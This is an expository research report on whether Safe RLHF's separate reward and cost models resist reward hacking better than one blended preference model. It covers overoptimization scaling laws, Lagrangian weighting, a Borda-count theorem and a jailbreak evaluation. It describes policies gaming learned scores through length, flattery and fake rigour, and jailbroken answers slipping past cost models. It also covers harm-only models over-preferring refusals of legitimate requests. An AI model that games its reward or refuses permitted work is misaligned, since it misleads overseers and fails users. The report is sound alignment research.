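# Whether separate reward and cost models resist exploitation better than one blended preference model

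## Preference scores, cost scores and what it means to exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. A second model learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer. The language model then produces new answers, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

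A preference score can be exploited because it is only an estimate of what people would prefer, fitted to a limited number of comparisons. Training against it amounts to searching for answers that score highly, whether or not people would agree with the score. One proposal for containing this problem splits the score into a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and sets a limit on the harm score. The best-known version is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). But two learned scores are not obviously harder to exploit than one, since the cost model, the limit and the weight that enforces the limit may each have weaknesses of their own.

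### From comparisons to a training signal

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. A preference model (any model trained on human comparisons to score answers) gives each answer a number R, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is then

P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two scores, it gives 50% when they are equal, 73% for a lead of one point and 95% for a lead of three. Developers fit the preference model by adjusting its parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over the whole dataset. In practice, they build the model by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number.

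Only differences between scores appear in the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine what a score of zero means. Annotators compare answers to one prompt at a time, so the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't matter when the score is only used to rank answers, but a rule such as "the average harm score must stay below zero" needs a fixed zero, and Safe RLHF needs an extra kind of label to set it.

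The language model in training goes by the name of policy, because the theory treats it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), raises the average score of the policy's answers. If nothing holds the policy back it can drift far from where it began and end up in places where the scores are wrong. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training:

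maximize E[R(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, E the average over prompts and answers, π the policy and π_ref the reference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each answer the policy gives, it takes the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, then averages the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities. τ is the weight of the KL penalty.

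The exact solution to this problem is a policy that gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(R/τ). When τ is 1, scoring two points above another answer improves an answer's odds against it about sevenfold. If the preference model wrongly overrates an answer by ten points, its odds improve by a factor of about 22,000. The penalty on rare answers grows only with the logarithm of their rarity, so a large enough scoring mistake can outweigh it.

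Two other optimization methods are common in this literature. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, samples N answers and returns the one with the highest learned score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate preference model.

### Exploitation

In this report, exploitation means a rise in a learned score during optimization without a matching rise in the quality the score stands for. We can measure it by subtracting the rise in the policy's true quality since the start of training from the rise in its average learned score, with both on the same scale. If the difference widens as optimization continues, the policy is exploiting the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the common forms of exploitation in language models: needless length, flattery of the user's opinions,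 deferential formatting, and made-up reasoning that looks rigorous.

True quality can't be measured directly. Human raters can estimate it, but tracing a whole curve that way takes an enormous number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a workaround that later work has often copied. They treated the score of a preference model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as true quality. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as the imperfect score. They then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, using PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

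The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed, flattened and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to it, using the distance d = √KL between the optimized policy and its starting point:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero by construction. α measures the early gain from optimization, and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces that gain. β shrank smoothly as the preference models grew. On the best-of-N curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. Past that point, the answers are worse than they would be with no optimization. The team fitted this curve on values of N up to 1,000 before running N = 60,000, and the prediction held.

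Independent noise in the learned score can explain why the gold score rises more slowly, but not why it falls. If the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing high-scoring answers selects for both in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain in the learned score is a real gain in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the preference model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the preference model may have learned that longer is better without limit, and a policy optimized hard enough will produce answers far past the length at which the rule stops holding. Both the noise and this breakdown fit the definition of exploitation, but the breakdown is much worse.

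The design's inventors acknowledge its limits. The gold model comes from the same family as the small ones, so they may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal. The comparison also can't measure any gap between what the gold model rewards and what people want. The policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a preference model on purpose, but Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems that could.

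A newer study repeats the design at a larger scale and asks about the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. They first prove a ceiling for a simplified world in which true quality follows a bell curve. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true quality can be at most

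√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL distance the policy may travel and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Data enters only through its logarithm. Letting the policy travel much further than about log M buys nothing more and invites exploitation.

Their experiments also found slow growth. The best gold score that any amount of optimization could reach rose roughly in line with √log M, and a straight line or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest preference model, the experiments could not distinguish √log M from log M, so the evidence is stronger for logarithmic growth than for the exact square root. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by about 11%, so reducing exploitation this way takes much more data. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted answers from a fixed pool of samples rather than training a policy, which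 they name as a next step.

The problem can occur even without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO-type training, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers replacing the gold score.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. They show that when every possible policy is allowed, a proxy meets this standard only if it is the true reward on another scale or if one of the two functions is constant. Almost any learned score fails that test, whether it comes from a reward model, a cost model or a blend of the two. Splitting the score therefore cannot make it unhackable, and can only change how much optimization is needed to exploit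 it and how bad the result is.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more usable definition. A score is a proxy if it correlates with true quality on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true quality below that of the base policy. One example is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When trained to maximize average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely but left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

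This standard is stricter than a widening gap between learned and true score. On the best-of-N curve above, Laidlaw and colleagues would call it hacking only beyond d = α/β, but the gap opens much earlier. A policy that doesn't count as hacking by their standard can still have gained far less than its learned score suggests. The gap is the better measure for comparing one blended score with separate reward and cost scores, because a method could delay the collapse in true score without reducing the optimization wasted on raising only the learned score, or the reverse.

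The evidence on the KL penalty looks mixed because the two teams measured different things. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty did not improve quality at the same distance. They add that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues, using a large preference model as the truth and a small one as the proxy, found that a policy trained without any penalty fell to a true score of 9.16, against 16.37 for the base policy. The best KL penalty in their sweep gave 16.81. A penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows much faster for answers the base policy would almost never give, reached 16.94. These results are compatible, because stopping early also prevents a collapse. But it doesn't correct the errors in the proxy score, and finding the best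 setting in the sweep required the true score, which no developer has.

### Scoring error and trade-off imbalance

Every preference model makes mistakes before any policy trains against it. The first-round models of Dai and colleagues ranked 78% of held-out pairs correctly for helpfulness and 74% for harm. Some of this ordinary scoring error is disagreement among annotators, and as long as the policy stays where it started, the mistakes fall in both directions and largely cancel. Exploitation begins when optimization moves the policy toward answers that the model mistakenly scores too favorably. Held-out accuracy is an unreliable guide to exploitation because the test uses answers like those the model saw in training, and the trained policy may produce quite different ones. Still, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that preference models with equal error on held-out data are about equally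 robust to optimization.

A poor trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is easy to mistake for exploitation. A policy can put too much weight on either one even if both scores are perfectly accurate. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an early case. Many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question, which made them nearly useless. The paper attributes this to too much optimization for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem by changing the balance, without changing how replies were scored.

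This case may also involve exploitation, because the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where the preference model had few examples to learn from. An independent judge, meaning an evaluator that played no part in training and shares no training data with the models that did, can help distinguish exploitation from badly chosen weights. If the judge finds the answers as harmless as their scores indicate but unhelpful, the weights are at fault. If it finds harm in answers with excellent harmlessness scores, the score is at fault.

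This distinction matters because the part of Safe RLHF that gets the most attention is a method for weighting the reward and cost scores. Evidence that it balances helpfulness and harm better does not yet show that the two learned scores are harder to exploit.

### Safe RLHF, step by step

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They collected three to six answers to each prompt and formed every possible pair. Annotators first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then ranked the two answers in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and were told to judge these qualities independently.

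These are dual-preference labels, and they can point in opposite directions. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, one response might give well-organized instructions and another might refuse with a legal warning. The annotator can rank the instructions higher on helpfulness and the refusal higher on harmlessness without deciding which matters more. With a single-preference label, the annotator would have to make that decision for every pair. Both sets of rankings cover the same pairs, so the reward and cost models each get as much data as a single preference model would, but the annotators have more work to do.

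The reward model R is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C works the other way up: in its data the "winner" w of a pair is the more harmful answer and l the less harmful one, so a high cost means more harm. Its training loss for one pair is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l)),

where s is +1 for an answer that annotators marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The opening term is the usual comparison. The other two supply what comparisons cannot, a fixed zero. For an answer marked harmful, the loss is small when C is well above zero (0.13 at C = 2) and large when C is below it (2.13 at C = −2). For an answer marked safe it is the reverse. Dai and colleagues justify this by imagining a borderline answer with a cost of exactly zero. A harmful answer "beats" the borderline one on harm, a safe answer loses to it,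 and so the safety labels become Bradley–Terry comparisons like any others.

Because of the zero point, a cost has a rough meaning on its own. Considering only the safety terms, a cost of −3 corresponds to a chance of about 5% that an annotator would mark the answer harmful. The first-round cost model gave about 96% of test answers a cost with the correct sign, and the models from the two later rounds did so for about 85%. A false acceptance occurs when a cost model or a safety filter scores a harmful answer as safe. Training for helpfulness gives a policy more incentive to find this error than any other.

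What Dai and colleagues wanted was a policy that maximizes R while every single answer keeps C at or below zero. They judged that hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and relaxed it to a condition on the average:

maximize E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0.

The constant d sets how strict the limit is. It was 0 in the first round of training, so the average cost had to stay at or below zero. In the second and third rounds it was 3, which lowered the limit to −3. Limiting the average cost is weaker than limiting the cost of every answer, because very safe answers to some prompts can make up for harmful answers to others.

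To enforce the limit, the method borrows the Lagrangian technique from constrained optimization. The policy trains on R − λC, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a weight that can't be negative and that changes during training. Write J_C for the measured average cost plus d, so that a positive J_C means the policy is over the limit. After each step of policy training the multiplier moves according to

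ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α · λ(k) · J_C,

where k counts the steps and α is now a step size, unrelated to the α in the curves of Gao and colleagues. While the policy is over the limit λ grows, harm costs more, and the policy shifts towards safer answers. Once it is comfortably inside the limit λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. Working with the logarithm keeps λ above zero. With the first-round settings (λ starting at 1, α at 0.01), an average cost two points over the limit raises λ by about 2% in a step. J_C itself is a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs, so no person checks the quantity that steers λ.

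A detail of the implementation matters for what follows. Dai and colleagues attach half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost, then divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. When one multiplies this out, what each answer contributes is

(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref),

with β, the penalty coefficient, set at 0.1 (again a different β from the one in the curves). The weights on helpfulness and on harm always add up to one, and the pull towards the reference policy stays the same whatever λ does. So when λ is small, nearly all the pressure of training falls on the reward model, and when λ is large nearly all of it falls on the cost model.

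They ran the entire procedure three times, each time with freshly labelled answers and newly trained reward and cost models. Each round started from the previous round's policy, which also became the new reference for the KL penalty. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the prompts that succeeded. Fresh labels are themselves a known remedy for exploitation, and a blended preference model could have benefited from them too. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new preference model each time, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score, provided the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Human annotators found far fewer harmful answers after the three rounds, but that reduction combines the effects of separating the models and repeating the procedure.

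### Three kinds of separation

Safe RLHF changes three things about ordinary RLHF at once, and each can exist without the next.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can be labelled separately and still be merged in the training signal. *Constitutional AI* (2022) recounts that in Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers labelled the two qualities in separate collections, so they never had to weigh one against the other within a pair. The researchers then trained "HH" models on both collections together.

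The preference models can also be separate. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compares helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models trained on the same collection of comparisons. It does not train a policy on their scores, so it addresses how accurate the models are but leaves open how they hold up under optimization.

With separate reward and cost models, a developer can either fix the weight ν in advance and train on R − νC, which Dai and colleagues call reward shaping, or use a multiplier that adjusts the weight in response to measured cost.

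A cost model needs harm labels and a multiplier needs a cost model, so one could move from a blended preference model to Safe RLHF by adding these one at a time and see which addition reduces exploitation. A comparison that makes all three changes at once can't show which one was responsible.

In theory, splitting reward from cost could make exploitation harder. Wang and colleagues trace exploitation to compression. A single number has to stand for truthfulness, safety, tone and much else, so very different answers end up with the same score, and optimization drifts to whichever is easiest to produce. Two scores lose less of this information. A helpful but dangerous answer and a safe but useless one may tie on a blended score, but they can't tie on both reward and cost. At each update, though, the policy still trains on one number, R − λC, so the two answers can tie again. Laidlaw and colleagues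 argue that constrained reinforcement learning in general can prevent the misbehaviour that comes from a flawed reward, but only by shifting the difficulty to the choice of constraints and weights.

The table lists where exploitation could occur and what would reveal it. The averaged limit differs from the other entries because a policy can exploit it even if every individual score is accurate.

| Place | Present in | How the policy could gain without improving | What would reveal it |
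|---|---|---|---|
| Blended score | RLHF with one preference model | Answers that the single model overrates on helpfulness, on safety, or on the exchange between them | The blended score climbs while an independent judge, rating helpfulness and harm separately, sees no matching gain |
| Reward model | Reward shaping, Safe RLHF | Length, flattery or a confident tone that raises the helpfulness score | Learned helpfulness rises faster than judged helpfulness |
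| Cost model | Reward shaping, Safe RLHF | Harmful answers with a cost below zero (false acceptances) | The judge finds harm in answers that the cost model scores as safe, and finds it more often as training goes on |
| Averaged limit | Safe RLHF | Very low costs on easy prompts that offset harmful answers on hard ones | The share of harmful answers stays high while the average cost meets the limit |
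| Multiplier | Safe RLHF | A measured cost that is too low, which shrinks λ and moves the pressure of training onto the reward model | λ falls while judged harm does not |

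## What one blended preference model loses

A preference model trained on pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels, as Anthropic's early HH models were, combines the two standards into one score, and the developer never specifies how to trade them off.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that can put a harmful answer above a safe one that is almost as helpful. This is the strongest theoretical reason for keeping the two kinds of label apart. It is more specific than the argument from compression because it predicts which answers a pooled score will overrate.

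### The Borda-count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't given to the preference model. One example is the criterion an annotator was told to apply. Another is income. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns to stop mentioning Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students, because most of the customers giving feedback are well off and would rather read something else.

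Fix a prompt, and let p(a, b) be the fraction of all labels, whatever the criterion behind them, that favor answer a over answer b. The Borda count of a is its average winning rate:

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all answers b.

The theorem is that the fitted scores satisfy R(a) > R(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). It assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of answers, a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and the same mix of criteria for every pair. Real data breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, and the last one matters most.

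Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, at the best fit, the winning rate the model predicts for a, averaged over its opponents, equals a's actual winning rate. At the best fit, no small change to R(a) can reduce the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to R(a) must be zero, which gives this equality.

BC(a) = average of σ(R(a) − R(b)) over all answers b

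An answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so a higher Borda count always goes with a higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a single true set of scores had generated the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues asked what the same fit does to RLHF data when no such set exists. Later work, including *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and An and Du's review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), treats their answer as established.

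### Three answers to one prompt

A prompt that invites harm could get three answers. H is detailed and harmful, A is safe and still useful, and S is a bare refusal. In this example, helpfulness judges supply 60% of the labels and harmlessness judges the other 40%.

| Answer | Utility to helpfulness judges | Utility to harmlessness judges | Borda count | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
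| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

H beats both other answers in every helpfulness label, so its win rate is 0.6. A beats H in 40% of labels and S in 60%, so its average win rate is 0.5. The pooled score therefore ranks H first, even though A is nearly ideal by both standards and has by far the highest expected utility.

No mix of labels makes A the outright winner. If a fraction q of the labels are for helpfulness, the Borda counts are q for H, ½ for A and 1 − q for S, so H wins when q is above a half and S wins when q is below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain why in another result. Borda count replaces each judge's utility for an answer with the answer's rank in the pool and averages the ranks, so A's utility of 0.9 counts only as second place out of three.

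The error exists before any policy trains, and optimization then exploits it. The Bradley–Terry scores for this example are about 0.27 for H, 0 for A and −0.27 for S. Suppose a policy starts by giving each answer equal probability, for an expected utility of 0.63, and is trained on these scores under a KL penalty. As the penalty weight τ falls to about 0.35, expected utility rises to 0.66. As τ shrinks further, nearly all the probability moves to H and expected utility drops to 0.60, below where it began. Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in their gold scores, but here it comes from how the fit combines the labels, so a bigger preference model or more comparisons would not help.

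Safe RLHF's ingredients handle the example well. The reward model ranks the answers H, A, S. The cost model, with its safe/unsafe labels, puts H above zero and the other two below. A limit on the cost of each answer rules out H, and A is the more helpful of the two that remain. (The limit Dai and colleagues enforce applies only to the average cost, which leaves some room for H.)

Separating the helpfulness and harm comparisons would not have been enough, however. These judges are perfectly consistent, so their comparisons show only the order of the answers, not the distances between them. A fit to each set will space the answers evenly, say 1, 0 and −1 on helpfulness for H, A and S, and the same on harm. With a fixed weight ν, the combined score R − νC is then 1 − ν for H, 0 for A and ν − 1 for S. No value of ν puts A strictly ahead, which is the same failure as before. The safe/unsafe labels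 fix this by raising the cost of H and lowering the cost of A. With costs of 2, −1 and −2, for instance, A scores highest for any weight between 1/3 and 1.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under hidden context, no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank options correctly by expected utility. In the example above, if A had been worth only 0.1 to both groups, every comparison would have come out the same, but H would have had the highest expected utility.

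Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) go further in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. They treat training as choosing which of a model's existing strategies to apply to which prompts, when the model can't tell every prompt apart. They show that for any pretrained model and any training method, there is some objective on which the trained model falls far short of the best it could do, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The shortfall is a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Here the hidden context is the prompt itself, so the result also applies to a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

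### When the loss is large

The three-answer example assumes that judges never waver. If H is only slightly more helpful than A, real annotators will sometimes pick A, and how often they do so indicates how small the difference is. Suppose judges always pick the better answer when the gap is wide, but pick the better of two close answers (1 against 0.9) with probability s. The Borda count of H becomes 0.3(1 + s) and that of A becomes 1 − s/2. H then wins only if s is above 0.875, which is a lot of consistency to expect on such a close comparison.

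*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a general bound on the damage. Distortion is the highest average utility any answer could achieve, divided by the average utility of the answer a method picks. Let k measure how sharply annotators respond to differences in utility, so that a difference of u produces a choice with probability σ(ku). The distortion of the Borda winner is then at most

((k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)))².

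For utilities between 0 and 1, this comes to 1.17 when k is 1 and about 25 when k is 10. The loss is therefore sure to be small when annotators are noisy but can be large when they are consistent, so cleaner labels could make a pooled score worse.

The outcome also depends on which other answers are in the pool. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favors compromise answers, the ones no group strongly objects to, and ranks polarizing ones lower. That seems to contradict what happened to A, but the result changes if the pool also includes a near-copy of A that both groups like slightly less. A beats the copy every time, which raises its Borda count to 0.67, while H stays at 0.6. A slightly worse copy of H would have strengthened H instead. Halpern and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a serious flaw, because the number of paraphrases in a pool reflects how the developer sampled answers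 as much as what people want.

Favoring compromise can also be a mistake. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the first answer is worth 10 to 60% of judges and 0 to the rest, the second is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and the third is worth 2 to everyone. The first has an expected utility of 6, against 2.8 for the second, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the second has the highest Borda count.

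Pooling does no harm where the two criteria agree about a pair. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) includes a lemma showing that if every hidden context ranks one option above another, so does the pooled score. The loss occurs only where the criteria conflict, and the worst conflicts are uncommon in ordinary data. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) searched the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which has about 90,000 prompts with two answers each, for pairs in which the answers differ in severity of harm and the more helpful one is less safe. It found 3,552, or roughly 4%. These conflicts still matter because optimization pushes a policy toward any answer the score overrates, however rare it was in the training data. Jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into answers it should refuse, often work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness.

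### The jailbreak experiment

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether pooling helpfulness and harmlessness labels makes a preference model more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They fine-tuned three copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's public helpful-and-harmless comparisons, one on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels, and one on both. They tested each model on 187 pairs of ChatGPT and Claude answers to jailbreak prompts. Each pair had one safe answer and one jailbroken answer, and they counted how often the model scored the jailbroken one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with human annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

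| Preference model | Training labels | Prefers the jailbroken answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

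The harmlessness model almost never prefers a jailbroken answer, but it does no better than chance on helpfulness. The pooled model keeps most of the helpfulness but loses much of the safety.

The lower rows use the paper's own remedy, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The mean-and-variance version outputs a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The chance that a beats b is Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(v(a) + v(b))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced values. An answer that helpfulness judges rate highly and harmlessness judges rate poorly should get a wide range. Risk-averse scoring ranks answers by the 1st percentile of their range, so a single bad verdict counts heavily. For example, one prompt asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut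 down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gives the jailbroken article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a higher variance, so the refusal scores higher at the 1st percentile.

Without risk-averse scoring, both distributional models preferred the jailbroken answer more often than the standard pooled model did. With it, the categorical model preferred the jailbroken answer in 25 pairs, roughly half the standard model's 47. The mean-and-variance model did so in 38, an improvement small enough that chance could explain much of it. Even the categorical model's rate is several times that of the model trained only on harmlessness.

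The paper's most important caveat is that the 25.1% figure comes from partly relabeled data. In Anthropic's data, the helpfulness prompts are mostly ordinary requests, while the harmlessness prompts are mostly attempts to draw out something harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that models trained on the original pooled labels could identify the type of prompt and apply the matching standard, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard as the human annotators, its labels matched theirs 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with their annotators. The 25.1% figure therefore reflects the effect of pooling when the prompt gives no clue to the standard. It probably overstates the harm from pooling Anthropic's data as collected, though a well-disguised jailbreak does give a misleading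 clue.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also didn't test a combination of separate models or train a policy. They point out that a developer who knows the criterion behind each label could train separate models and combine them explicitly, but they wanted a method for cases where nobody recorded the criterion. The experiment shows that a pooled score performs worse than a harmlessness score on these 187 pairs, but not that a pair of scores would beat the pooled score on both safety and helpfulness after optimization.

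Later papers have restated the theorem more often than they have rerun the experiment. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the mean-and-variance method to a related problem, disagreement among human annotators. Trained with the original loss, the model picked the preferred answer only 53% of the time on one dataset and 57% on another, compared with 65% to 68% for standard Bradley–Terry models. It also did barely better than chance at telling pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. A modified version that also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference matched the standard models on accuracy and detected disagreement somewhat better. Learning a spread can therefore still be useful, but the original 2023 version doesn't transfer well to ordinary disagreement.

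Tanwar and Atanasova come closest to a replication, using the original labels. They trained 54 small preference models, built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and ran them on standard benchmarks. The mixed models averaged 50% on the 17 helpfulness tests, about the same as the helpfulness-only models' 51%. On the harmlessness tests they scored 61%, against 71% for the harmlessness-only models. The paper's headline figures look worse, with mixed models keeping only 57% of the correct helpfulness judgments and 62% of the correct harmlessness ones. But that measure counts a judgment as available if either specialist (the helpfulness-only or the harmlessness-only model) got it right. This is a tough comparison because the two specialists often disagree, so one of them is usually right.

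The mechanism here seems to differ from the theorem's. If the prompt reveals the criterion, a model with unlimited capacity loses little from pooling, but small networks do lose something. About half of the neurons that matter most to one specialist also matter most to the other. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from each specialist into a mixed model, the two copies tended to push its harmlessness judgments in opposite directions. Larger models may have less of this interference.

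Their results also count against relying on a harm score alone, because the models trained only on harmlessness comparisons had learned mostly to prefer refusals. On prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, those models preferred the answer to the refusal 5.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the mixed models.

### The case for overall judgments

The theorem shows a problem with pooled labels. A blended preference model can also learn from overall judgments, in which each annotator weighs both qualities, and this avoids the problem in the three-answer example. A judge who gives 60% weight to helpfulness and 40% to harmlessness will prefer A to H and H to S every time. Because she weighs the two qualities before labeling, a model fitted to her comparisons ranks A first. The example is therefore an argument against pooling labels based on different criteria, and only indirectly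 against using a single score.

Overall judgments can also capture trade-offs that a reward score, a cost score and one weight can't. For example, one user might ask how much alcohol would be dangerous with his own medication, and another might ask how to get into a neighbor's locked shed. Suppose that for both questions, a full answer has reward 2 and cost 1, and a cautious answer has reward 1 and cost 0. A judge could reasonably prefer the full answer about the medication and the cautious one about the shed. But under R − λC, the full answer scores higher on both questions if λ is below 1 and lower on both if λ is above 1.

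Separate models often go wrong because the costs are wrong. Advice about one's own medicine should get a lower cost than help with a break-in, and a cost model can learn the difference because it receives the prompt along with the answer. Correcting the costs helps less when the harm is equal but how acceptable it is changes, for example because the person asking is the only one at risk. Safe RLHF's separate rankings give annotators no way to mark a risk as worth taking.

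Other methods with a single weight face the same difficulty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents a method for steering answers as the model generates them. The method uses a small set of calibration prompts to choose one λ so that the average cost meets the limit. The paper acknowledges that the result may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones users send.

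It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) shows answers from policies trained with harmlessness weights of 0.5 and 0.8. When asked for harmless relationship advice, the two policies gave much the same advice in a different tone. Both declined to write an explicit scene between two adults, but only the policy trained at 0.5 offered to write something milder. These are a few chosen examples, but they suggest that a global weight does little damage on clearly benign prompts and matters more on borderline ones.

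A developer can also choose the standard prompt by prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes separate helpfulness and safety models, the latter trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. Each general query goes to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset. This makes the criterion explicit and so removes the hidden context, but a harmful request assigned to the helpfulness dataset would get no safety score.

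Overall judgments bring back hidden context because annotators weigh helpfulness and harm differently. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and found substantial disagreement about the better answer in 39% of the pairs. In a hand-checked sample of these disagreements, 5% of the pairs contained one answer that complied and one that refused, and 20% contained two refusals. A model fitted to such labels combines the annotators' different trade-offs between helpfulness and harm by Borda count. Separate labels avoid combining those trade-offs, but a reward model for helpfulness still has to average over annotators' tastes, such as how long an answer should be, which was involved in 38% of the sampled disagreements.

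## When a constraint and a weighted sum train the same policy

Safe RLHF changes its weight on harm throughout training, but in theory the final result is mostly the same as training on a fixed score. Under fairly mild conditions, the policy that solves the constrained problem also maximizes R − λ*C, where λ* is a fixed number. A developer who knew λ* in advance could train on that blended score and get the same policy, with the same mistakes. This is the strongest theoretical argument that keeping reward and cost separate does not, on its own, make them harder to exploit.

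### The duality result

The argument rests on a theorem from constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes one reward while keeping other quantities within set limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves the theorem for agents that act over many steps. Safe RLHF applies this setup to a chatbot, with the limit on E[C] at zero.

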